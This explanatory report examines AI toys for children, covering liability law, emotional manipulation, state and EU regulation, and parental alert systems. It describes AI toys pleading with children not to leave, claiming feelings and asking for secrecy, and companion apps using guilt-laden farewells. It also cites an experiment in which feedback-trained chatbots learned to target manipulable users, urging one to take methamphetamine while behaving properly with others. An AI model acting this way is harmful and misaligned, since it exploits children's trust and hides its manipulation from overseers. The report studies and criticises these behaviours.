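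The maker would probably argue that the bear worked and only its words did harm. US courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims from two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. A toy that composes its own advice is harder to compare to a book. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her teenage son's death, but only over the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling.

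The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component. Under the usual rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially helped build it into a product that turned out to be defective. This gives model suppliers an awkward incentive to avoid helping toy makers. A company that rents a general-purpose model to any paying customer can argue that it knew nothing about the toy, while a company that helps a toy maker adapt the model for four-year-olds takes on more legal risk.

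Retailers may share liability in many states, which matters when the maker is a small company abroad. Courts disagree about online marketplaces. A California appeals court held in 2020 that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery from a third-party seller, while the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Amazon was not the seller of third-party goods.

All these claims require an injury, and most of the failures that testers found would not cause one that a US court would readily compensate. A bear that talks about sex may badly upset a child without causing physical harm. Consumer protection law suits these cases better because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices before a child is hurt. Curio's app, for example, tells parents that its toys don't discuss adult themes or violence, and such a promise is deceptive if it is untrue in a way that matters to buyers.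 The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can order the company to stop and fine it for breaking the order.

US product-safety law offers less protection against unsuitable answers. Murray and colleagues count more than 100 tests and standards for toys, covering hazards such as sharp edges, lead and small batteries, but not conversation. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury. A toy that tells children where to find matches might have such a defect, though Congress wrote the duty with physical faults in mind.

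A new Product Liability Directive will make European law clearer for products put on the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. Families can also claim against the maker of a defective component, which could include the AI model's supplier, and against the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, and a court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A maker that still controls the toy's software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

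The directive may not cover harmful answers either, because its preamble excludes information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product after a reader injured her foot by following its health tip, which said to leave grated horseradish on for hours instead of minutes. A toy maker could cite that case. The family's best reply is that the newspaper only printed someone's advice, whereas the bear's software generated the answer, and the maker sold the bear to answer children.

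## Emotional manipulation: the evidence and the legal limits

A toy can avoid every unsuitable subject and still put pressure on a child. Suppose six-year-old Nora is talking to her bear when her father calls her to dinner. She says goodbye, and the bear answers, "Please don't go, I'll be lonely." No filter for sex, violence or self-harm would catch that sentence. But the claim is untrue, because the language model does nothing between conversations, and hearing it makes Nora feel guilty about going to dinner.

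### What makes influence manipulative

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Someone who persuades Nora gives her reasons she can weigh, whereas manipulation tends to stop working once she understands it. The bear's plea is manipulation by this definition even though she hears every word, because she cannot tell that the bear will not be lonely.

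A bear that tells a good story may also make Nora late for dinner, but this is ordinary engagement because she stays for a story she likes. Comfort is harder to separate from manipulation. If she says she is frightened and the bear replies, "That sounds scary. Shall we tell Mum?", it calms her and directs her to someone who can help. "Tell me instead, I understand you best" might calm her just as well, but it steers her away from her mother.

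Advertisers are usually open with adults about wanting to sell something. In 2004, an American Psychological Association task force concluded that children under about eight do not understand that advertisers are trying to persuade them. A sales pitch from a toy that poses as a young child's friend is therefore close to manipulation.

An AI toy can manipulate a child without anyone at the company intending it. The maker may only have told the model to be warm and keep the conversation going, but the text it learned from contains many scenes in which a friend begs someone to stay. Training a model to win users' approval can make the problem worse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an experiment by Marcus Williams and colleagues, who trained models on feedback from simulated users. One chatbot told a man trying to give up methamphetamine that he needed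 a small hit to get through the week. Even when only about 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave properly with everyone else. There is no public evidence that toy makers train models this way, but if one did, an adult testing the toy might see nothing wrong.

### How a toy can hold on to a child

Memory makes a toy's friendship more convincing. A bear that asks on Tuesday about the nightmare a child described on Monday seems to have been thinking about her. Unprompted questions about her feelings, such as "Are you sad today?", also prolong the conversation and lead her to reveal more for the toy to remember.

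Brookings notes that many AI toys are marketed with promises of "companionship" or "meaningful conversation". Daily Voice reports that some Amazon listings offered toys that could copy a family member's voice. Nora might find it harder to refuse a toy that says "Please don't go" in her grandmother's voice.

A toy that asks a child not to tell her parents about a conversation is doing something more serious than pleading with her to stay. Adults who abuse children make the same request, and the child needs to learn to refuse it. The Eiliko robot's promise to keep a reporter's secrets safe was different because it invited confidences, which a child might reasonably want.

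Rewards can also discourage a child from stopping, for example when a toy counts how many days in a row she has played and resets the count if she misses one. Points for finishing a reading exercise are less troubling because the exercise has an end.

Subscriptions are a normal way to pay for servers, but they also give a toy company a reason to want children strongly attached to its product. The chatbot in Alilo's rabbit costs $4.99 a month, and if the parents cancel, the rabbit stops talking with the child. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, companion apps for general users go further. Some message inactive users with lines like "I miss you", and Replika charges for certain relationship types, such as partner or spouse. A toy would do much the same by telling a child that they could stay friends only if her parents paid.

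### What researchers have seen toys do

PIRG's 2025 tests provide direct evidence that toys discourage children from leaving. Two of the four toys tested did so at times, and NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* quotes the group's finding that some toys "act dismayed" when a user has to go. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's wider conclusion that the toys have "new tactics that can keep kids engaged for longer".

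The testers recorded what the toys said but did not test whether it would have kept a child from leaving. Daily Voice's account of PIRG's 2026 tests includes no findings about goodbyes, so it does not show whether toys have improved on this point.

Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told Education Week that the toys its researchers tested have "dangerous, manipulative tendencies". Steyer also complained that nobody had tested them on children in a realistic way. Without such tests, it is harder to know how much these tendencies affect children.

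*Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) describes a University of Cambridge study in which researchers observed 14 children playing with Gabbo, an AI toy, alongside their parents. The study was part of a project on children up to the age of five. Gabbo could not always tell a parent's voice from a child's, so it struggled to join in when they played together. This matters because young children learn to take turns, and to understand what another person means, largely by playing with others.

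The toy was also bad at pretend play. When a child said it was time to sleep, Gabbo replied that it did not sleep. When a five-year-old said "I love you," it answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." According to the university, when a three-year-old said "I'm sad," the toy misheard, replied that it was a happy little bot and suggested keeping the fun going.

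In these exchanges, Gabbo seemed more likely to hurt a child's feelings by failing to notice them than to manipulate the child skilfully. Emily Goodacre, a developmental psychologist who worked on the study, worried that children might not understand that the toy has no real emotions, and might become confused or form an unhealthy relationship with it. Better speech recognition and a warmer model would probably fix the awkward replies, but they would also make it easier for children to believe the toy has feelings.

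The study covered 14 children and one toy, so it cannot show how common these failures are across the market. Watching children play with Gabbo also cannot show how months of nightly conversation would affect them.

### Do children believe robots?

Experiments with other machines suggest that children take a robot's claims about itself seriously. In a 2012 study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spent about 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, which researchers secretly controlled. An experimenter then ordered Robovie into a closet, while it protested that this was unfair and said it was scared. In interviews afterwards, most of the children attributed feelings to Robovie and thought it could be a friend, though the 15-year-olds were less likely to think so than the younger children. The children knew that Robovie was a robot, so telling a child that an AI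 toy is a machine may not stop the child from feeling sorry for it.

Robots can also change children's answers to simple questions. Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues (2018) asked 43 children aged seven to nine to judge which lines on a screen were the same length. Alone, the children got 87% right. When three small robots first gave the same wrong answers aloud, the score fell to 75%, and about three quarters of the children's wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults in the same test did not follow the robots.

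In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), a team at MIT led by Randi Williams tested whether a talking doll could influence children aged 4 to 10. The doll persuaded some children to change their judgement of whether an act was wrong, but not to disobey an instruction. Whether children turn to a device also seems to depend on the subject. In a 2022 study, Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch found that children, especially older ones, preferred to ask a voice assistant about facts and a person about personal matters.

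These were short sessions, mostly with scripted or remotely controlled machines that the children had not used before. A toy that a child has slept beside for a year could have more influence, or less if the child has learned that it often talks nonsense.

### The evidence from adults' apps

The clearest evidence that software can keep people from ending a conversation comes from adults. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells in six popular companion apps. In roughly four in ten, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss or ignoring the goodbye.

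The team then tested these replies on about 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. The manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye, such as the number of messages people sent, by as much as 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

That last effect might restrain a company whose customers are adults. It would restrain a toy company less, because a six-year-old does not manage the subscription and her parents may never hear the goodbye. However, the apps' users had chosen companionship software and typed their messages, so the figures cannot be applied to children speaking to a toy.

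### What the toys might be good for

Children can learn from talking to a machine. Ying Xu and colleagues (2022) had 117 children aged three to six listen to a story, some with a conversational program that asked questions and responded to the answers. The children who talked with the program understood the story better than those who only listened, and about as well as children who talked with a person.

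Dana Suskind, a University of Chicago surgeon who studies early brain development, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier to read to a social robot, which shows no impatience. Suskind added that these children still have to learn to read in front of people, so the robot helps most if they eventually stop needing it. Some educators the Cambridge team consulted also thought interactive toys could help, but worried about children forming relationships with them.

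A toy can offer this kind of practice without claiming to be lonely. Xu's program needed the story's content and a pause for the child's answer. Warmth may help a shy child learn by keeping the child talking, as a maker could argue, but a toy can be warm and still leave the child free to close the book, for example by saying "Well done, you finished the page."

Another objection is that the toy may take time away from something better. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy, which AI toys often break. If a talking bear invents the story, the child invents less. But the effect depends on what the toy replaces. An hour with the bear might be worse than an hour of play with a brother but better than an hour of videos.

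Nobody has measured the long-term effects of AI toys on children. The Cambridge review's seven studies all date from 2019 to 2022, before large language models spread through consumer products. Only one of the toys studied, a reading robot called Luka, is on sale. R.J. Cross of PIRG has said that we won't know all the effects until the first children raised with AI companions grow up. Common Sense Media rates the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable", a judgement about what parents should do while the evidence is missing. A proper study would have to follow a few hundred children for several years, ideally comparing toys that claim to be a child's friend with toys that do not.

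### The plea under EU law

Two of the AI Act's bans could apply to a toy that says "Please don't go, I'll be lonely." Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

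The ban on exploiting age-related vulnerabilities fits AI toys better, because a regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique. The regulator must show that the system exploits a child's vulnerability and that its objective or effect is to materially distort the child's behaviour, so a company can be liable for a distortion it did not intend. The regulator must also show that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

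In its February 2025 guidelines on the bans, the European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, in return for digital rewards and praise. The harm in this example is physical and easy to foresee. The Commission also warns that human-like systems that simulate emotion can encourage unhealthy attachment in children and hold back their social development, so it does not limit the ban to physical harm.

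A toy bear's single plea for ten more minutes of play would not be significant harm, but the same plea every night for a year might count as such, since the Commission's guidelines take account of cumulative effects, the child's vulnerability and whether the harm is reversible. A regulator would need evidence of how a year of such pleas affects a child, and nobody has any. The Act also requires makers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but that duty does not stop a toy from claiming to be lonely.

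EU consumer law may be easier to apply when money is involved. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. The directive treats this practice as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to prove any effect on the child. If a toy bear says, "Ask Mummy to renew so I can keep talking," the maker has probably broken the rule. The UK kept this prohibition when it rewrote its consumer law in 2024.

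The bear's original plea does not mention buying anything, so an authority would have to rely on the directive's general rules. These ban practices that distort consumers' decisions, and a practice aimed at children is judged by its effect on an average child. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, a choice to keep using a service can be a decision the directive protects, so an authority could argue that the plea breaks these rules. The argument would be stronger if the family paid by the month or the hour.

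### China's draft rules

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures for comment that address the problem more directly. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with people emotionally. The measures would forbid providers from harming users through emotional manipulation or making it a design goal to replace human contact. Providers would also need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a child.

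The draft, which is not binding, would also require providers to give users an easy way to leave and prohibit them from obstructing users who ask to stop. The maker of a toy that says "Please don't go" to Nora could argue that the toy does not prevent her from leaving, but a regulator who combined this rule with the ban on emotional manipulation would have a good case. The service would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

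### California's reminders and the rules replacing them

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. A company that offers a companion chatbot must tell any user it knows to be a minor that they are talking to AI. At least every three hours during a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to a crisis service.

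A toy bear could follow all these rules and still plead with Nora to stay, saying "I'm an AI" at the start and "I'll be lonely" half an hour later. She would rarely hear the three-hour reminder, since few six-year-olds talk to a toy that long without a break. The crisis protocol would not apply either, because she has not mentioned hurting herself.

An earlier version of SB 243 required operators to take reasonable steps against manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final law omits that duty. Newsom also vetoed a companion bill, AB 1064, which the committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes as barring chatbots that could foreseeably harm minors in specified ways.

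California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 1119. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or from claiming that it is capable of emotion. The bear's plea does both. One such sentence would not necessarily break the law, because the company might still have taken reasonable measures. A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A family can sue only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a child's ordinary guilt at saying goodbye would not qualify.

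These duties start on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January after they are signed, so for the first half of 2027 the state will have neither the old duties nor the new ones. The state's sales ban will keep new chatbot toys off shelves in the meantime, but it will not restrict what toys already in homes, such as Nora's bear, may say.

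### New York's list of unsafe features

New York was the first state to regulate companion chatbots, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*. Since November 2025, it has required companies to remind all users repeatedly that they are not talking to a human and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Neither this law nor California's SB 243 prohibits an AI toy from claiming to be lonely.

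New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law on 28 October 2026. From 1 January 2027, it will prohibit twelve "unsafe AI companion features" for anyone under 18. The law covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. Companies must treat users as minors until an approved age check shows otherwise. A toy maker that asks for a child's birthday at set-up already knows that the user is a minor. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the attorney general to seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data.

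The table compares this law with California's SB 1119.

| Feature | New York, from 1 January 2027 | California, from 1 July 2027 (reasonable measures to prevent) |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering personal matters | Banned after 12 hours or once the session ends | Off by default; a parent can turn it on |
| Claiming to have feelings | Banned | Covered |
| Claiming friendship | Banned | Covers claims of special understanding based on a unique relationship |
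| Unprompted questions about feelings | Banned | Not listed, but encouraging emotional reliance is |
| Pleading when a child leaves | Banned as an emotional appeal | Covered as discouraging breaks |
| Asking for secrecy | Banned | Covers hiding use from parents or safety concerns from adults |
| Flattery | Banned | Covers excessive praise |
| Asking for money to keep the relationship | Not listed, but may be an emotional appeal | Covered |

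Under New York's law, "Please don't go, I'll be lonely" is unlawful on at least two grounds, as a claim of human emotion and as an emotional appeal. The attorney general does not need to show that Nora stayed or that she suffered. New York can therefore act without waiting for long-term studies, which avoids the problem that makes the EU's ban so hard to use. Rewards such as points and streaks are less clearly covered because neither state lists them, though New York's attorney general can add deceptive features, or features that simulate companionship, by regulation.

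### Are the definitions too broad?

The Business Council of New York State opposed the bill in a May 2026 memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would cover tutoring programs, language apps and research assistants that pose none of the risks of a companion. The council said that a tutor that told a student, "I think you did a great job on that answer," might be giving a personal opinion, and that a ban on unprompted emotional questions might stop a mental health program from asking how a user felt. It also called the 12-hour limit on memory arbitrary and objected that a company could face penalties even if its chatbot told every user that it was an AI.

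The sponsors addressed some of these objections. The enacted text omits an earlier ban on chatbots using words like "I" and "me", and only the attorney general can enforce it, though an earlier version also let individuals sue. It still has no general exemption for education. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill, defended its reach by pointing to teenagers' deaths. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) quotes Bores saying that lawmakers could no longer look New York parents in the eye and tell them "we are not taking the safety of their children seriously".

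A broad law would also be harder to evade, because makers already sell many AI toys as educational products and an exemption for tutors would encourage them to call any talking toy a tutor. The council's argument about disclosure is weaker for young children than for adults, since the children in Kahn's study sympathised with Robovie even though they knew it was a robot.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, considers several categories in New York's ban vague and says they leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In an interview for LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, she contrasted the state's flat prohibitions with California's approach, which relies more on risk assessments, audits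 and parental controls.

California's approach faced less resistance by the end. Companies can more easily accept a duty to take reasonable measures than a $25,000 penalty for a sentence their model generated. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Lawmakers later removed punitive damages and a general duty to ensure that chatbots pose no unreasonable risk to minors, as shown in the successive versions collected by CalMatters (2026). Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the final measure.

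For toys, the vagueness matters most in pretend play. New York bans replies suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is alive or feels human emotions. Read literally, this could stop a toy pirate from saying it is hungry, or a toy bear from yawning when a child puts it to bed. Gabbo's reply that it does not sleep, which the Cambridge researchers counted as a failure, would be the safer answer under New York law. A child who tells her bear to go to sleep has invented the game and knows its rules, but she hasn't agreed to any game if the bear begs her not to leave. The attorney general can write rules under the law and could allow pretend play that the child starts while banning the begging.

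## Parental controls and alerts

New York and California will soon restrict what a toy may say to a child, but neither state can monitor the conversations themselves. Parents can, at least in theory, through the toy's companion app. Some of the app's tools, such as time limits and blocked subjects, change what the toy does. Others, such as transcripts, mood reports and alerts, show parents what has already happened.

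### What the apps offer

Miko 3 gives parents many settings but little view of the conversation. Miko advertises in Apple's App Store that parents can set a bedtime, limit screen time and lock individual apps. However, AI for Education's *AI Toys Pose Child Safety Risks*, which summarises PIRG's 2025 tests, reports that the time limits covered the robot's apps but not its chatbot, so parents could turn off conversation but not limit how long a child used it. Common Sense Media found that Miko 3 gives parents no written transcripts, although Miko stores them. Parents who know that the stored text exists can ask to see it under COPPA.

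Curio's Grem and Bondu let parents read what the child and the toy said. OPB reports that Curio encourages families to monitor conversations and "insights" in its app. Bondu's app also lets parents set goals for the child. Both apps have a safety page that lists flagged conversations and highlights from recent chats.

FoloToy's Kumma had no parental controls when PIRG tested it in 2025, unless its choice of language models counts as one.

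In a buying guide, Curio recommends apps that let parents limit playtime, block extra content and choose the toy's subjects. These settings are simple and fairly predictable because they do not depend on interpreting what a child means. The reporting tools depend on such interpretation, and they performed worse in tests.

Common Sense Media found that alerts advertised as real-time arrived after significant delays, and that parents' transcripts were missing words without explanation. Bondu's app flagged a tester's self-harm statements for parents to review, but not the exchange about household chemicals that followed. The highlights in the two apps did not reflect the range of subjects the testers had discussed.

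Reports on a child's interests, development or mood were unreliable too. They draw on conversations with a single toy, and a child may ask it about dinosaurs only because it answers those questions well. A parent who trusts such a report may worry needlessly or be falsely reassured.

An alert can also fail if parents can't read it. Mashable reported that Shelby Knox, a campaigner at ParentsTogether, tested ChattyBear, a toy of uncertain origin. When Knox made a worrying statement, the bear expressed alarm and told Knox to speak to a trusted adult. Its app flagged the conversation, but the alert was in Chinese.

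### How an alert works, and how often it is wrong

An alert normally starts with a classifier, a program that scores a conversation much as a content filter does. If the score exceeds the maker's threshold, the parent gets a message. Some companies add a human check. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes such a system for teenagers who use ChatGPT. Software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small trained team reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, the company contacts parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI expects some false alarms but considers them better than not alerting parents.

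A toy has an extra source of error because its classifier usually works from a speech recognition transcript. When Gabbo misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad", a classifier using the mistaken transcript would have had nothing to flag. Small children also say alarming things in play. For example, a child pretending that a dragon is chasing a doll may say that everyone is going to die.

Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a real sign of distress, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that contain real distress and wrongly flag 1,998 of the other 99,900. Parents would receive about 21 false alarms for each real one.

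The maker can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the classifier then misses more distressed children. The figures below are illustrative and based on the assumption that the scores of distressed and ordinary conversations follow bell curves of the same width. This assumption determines how many more distressed children the classifier misses for a given reduction in false alarms.

| Threshold | Ordinary conversations flagged | Real cases caught, of 100 | Real cases missed | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | False alarms per real one |
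|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 101 |
| Low | 2% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 21 |
| High | 0.2% | 79 | 21 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Very high | 0.02% | 56 | 44 | 20 | 0.4 |

A child who talks to a toy three times a day has about 1,100 conversations a year. At the low threshold, her parents would get around 22 false alarms in that time and perhaps one real alert. At the very high threshold, false alarms would be years apart, but the classifier would miss almost half the real cases.

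People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. In a 2013 review, Sue Sendelbach and Marjorie Funk reported that 72% to 99% of hospital alarms were false and that staff became desensitised to them. Parents who keep getting alerts about harmless play, such as a story about a dragon, may well start ignoring them too.

Distress usually lasts longer than one conversation, so a classifier often has more than one chance to detect it. If a classifier catches 56% of cases and a frightened child mentions her fear on three separate days, the chance of missing all three would be about 9% if the misses were independent. The real chance is probably higher, because a child who describes her fear in words the classifier doesn't recognise is likely to use the same words again.

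Human reviewers can remove many false alarms, but a maker with 10,000 toys in use, each holding three conversations a day, would have about 630 flagged conversations to check daily at the low threshold. At two minutes each, that is 21 hours of reading a day. A company the size of Bondu might struggle to pay for it, and strangers would read hundreds of children's conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless.

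### What happened with alerts for teenagers

No toy maker has published error rates for its alerts. The closest evidence comes from general chatbots, whose makers began offering parental tools for teenagers in 2025.

OpenAI introduced its alerts in September 2025. A parent and a teenager have to link their accounts. The teenager must accept the link, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager removes it. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to teenagers who lose their accounts under its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August it added alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, parents still cannot read a teenager's chats through these controls. The controls and alerts end when the teenager turns 18 (Bonifacic,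 2026, *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*).

Common Sense Media's research arm tested the alerts that summer for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert.

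Alerts worked somewhat better on accounts that the testers had used for weeks. One account, tested before the August launch, received 990 prompts, which led to two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level statement. Another, tested after the launch, received 450 prompts, which also led to two alerts, both within the hour. Neither of the later alerts showed the parent when the conversation had happened, and OpenAI sent no more as the testers kept raising the same subjects.

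The ratio in the headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the system look worse than it is. Psychiatrists judged that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, but no parent would want 251 messages. One timely alert for each crisis would be reasonable. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is much harder to defend.

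OpenAI disputed the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. OpenAI checks a parent's identity before linking accounts, to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult, and Tech Times UK reports that this can take several hours. Once the accounts are linked, the company aims to send alerts in less than an hour. The Youth AI Safety Institute replied that it had linked some of its accounts for more than three hours, but it did not say how many, so the delay could explain part of the result. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, which makes it less likely that it was looking for a reason to criticise the company.

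The Institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious any one of them is. That conclusion rests on a handful of accounts, but OpenAI would have an obvious reason to design alerts that way. At a 2% false alarm rate, its reviewers would have to read about 20,000 harmless conversations for every million. Waiting for repeated signs reduces false alarms, as raising the alert threshold would, but it can miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time after months of asking about homework.

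The Institute also found that mental health apps designed for teenagers called a parent within 15 minutes of a similar statement. This may be partly because distress is common among their users. If 1 conversation in 20 contained real distress, the classifier in the example above would send five correct alerts for every two false ones. A toy bear is more like ChatGPT, because most conversations with it are ordinary.

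Other companies report less to parents. Bitdefender noted that Character.AI's parental tools did not alert parents to the content of conversations. Meta said in October 2025 that it would show parents the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI characters. In February 2026 it announced that Instagram would alert parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. Requiring repeated searches is another way to raise the threshold for an alert.

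### Do parents use these tools?

Few parents use the parental controls on teenagers' apps. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that parents were supervising about 400,000 of them, or 2%. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022.

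Parental controls probably get more use on AI toys than on other products, because a parent usually has to install the app before the toy will talk. But nobody has published figures on how many parents open the app again. In the Common Sense Media poll, 79% of parents were concerned about difficulty setting limits on a child's use of AI toys. The third of parents who could not say whether their child's toy had ever been inappropriate probably either do not read transcripts regularly or own a toy that does not provide them.

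An hour of talk could produce a 6,000-word transcript, which would take a parent about 25 minutes to read. Busy parents are among the people most likely to buy a toy that keeps a child company, and they have the least time for this. Summaries are quicker to read, but they depend on the same kind of software that missed most of what Common Sense Media's testers had discussed.

Parents can spot some warning signs without software. Curio advises them to watch for a child who gets more upset about leaving the toy than about leaving a friend, or who would rather talk to the toy than to them. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Mashable that parents should test the toy and its controls before giving it to a child, and ask the toy the questions they would least like the child to ask.

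### The child's privacy from parents

The parental controls standard in the UK's Children's Code requires a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity to give the child an obvious sign that this is happening. This matters for AI toys because a child may tell a toy things that she would not tell a parent. The service must also explain the controls in a way that suits the child's age, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests audio or video for children under six. A toy could do this by saying, "Your dad can read what we talk about," when a conversation starts. A toy that promises to keep secrets while its app sends transcripts to a parent would plainly fail the standard.

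In General Comment No. 25 (2021), which interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child for digital services, the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child said that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and that children are entitled to more privacy as they become able to make their own decisions. The committee also warned that careless monitoring can stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up a sensitive subject. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it.

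The girl who told her toy "I'm scared when Daddy shouts" is the hardest case. If the app belongs to her father, the alert goes to the person she fears. In US child protection data, about three quarters of people found to have abused or neglected a child are the child's parents. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a tester playing a 14-year-old girl with an abusive father wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

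Most fathers who shout are not abusers, and many would be upset that they had frightened a daughter and would want to know. Software has no good way to tell these fathers from abusive ones by a single sentence a child says to a toy. A maker could ask for a second contact at set-up, such as a grandparent, and send that person any alerts about fear at home, but a violent parent might enter another number of his own. The maker could instead send no alert and have the toy suggest talking to a teacher or calling a children's helpline, but a four-year-old is unlikely to call one.

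Human reviewers could judge flagged conversations better, but they might take on legal duties by doing so. Some US states, including Texas and New Jersey, require anyone who suspects child abuse to report it, so a toy company that pays people to read these conversations may have to report some of what they find to the authorities.

### Why young children may need transcripts

There is a good case for letting parents of the youngest children read full transcripts of their child's conversations with a toy. A four-year-old cannot judge whether a toy's answer was dangerous and may not be able to repeat it. Parents who test the toy first cannot know what it will say to the child later. Without a transcript, a family that complains to the maker has only the child's account of what the toy said. The loss of privacy is also small, because parents of a four-year-old already overhear most of what the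 child says.

Unlike a conversation a parent overhears, a transcript lasts and can leak. In the Common Sense Media poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data, while 27% were comfortable with storage if they could view and delete the data. Keeping only the toy's replies would not help much, since Miko's exposed files showed how much those replies reveal about the child.

The balance between parental oversight and a child's privacy changes with age. An eleven-year-old may want to ask about puberty or a falling-out with a parent, and would reasonably expect some privacy. An app could give parents full transcripts for children under about seven, then a list of topics for older children, with alerts only for serious danger. OpenAI's rules for teenagers already resemble that last stage.

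COPPA makes such a gradual change difficult because parents have the same right to see an eleven-year-old's stored conversations as a toddler's. The maker can protect an older child's privacy from her parents only by storing less. UK law is more flexible because the right of access belongs to the child. Under the ICO's guidance, a parent can use that right for a child who is too young to understand it, but a company should normally deal directly with a child who does understand it.

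### What the law requires

Few rules require toy makers to provide parental controls, and fewer require alerts. COPPA requires a company to tell parents what a child has said only if they ask. The Children's Code regulates parental controls but does not require services to offer them. The crisis protocols under California's SB 243 do not involve parents, but SB 1119 will give parents control over a chatbot's memory from July 2027.

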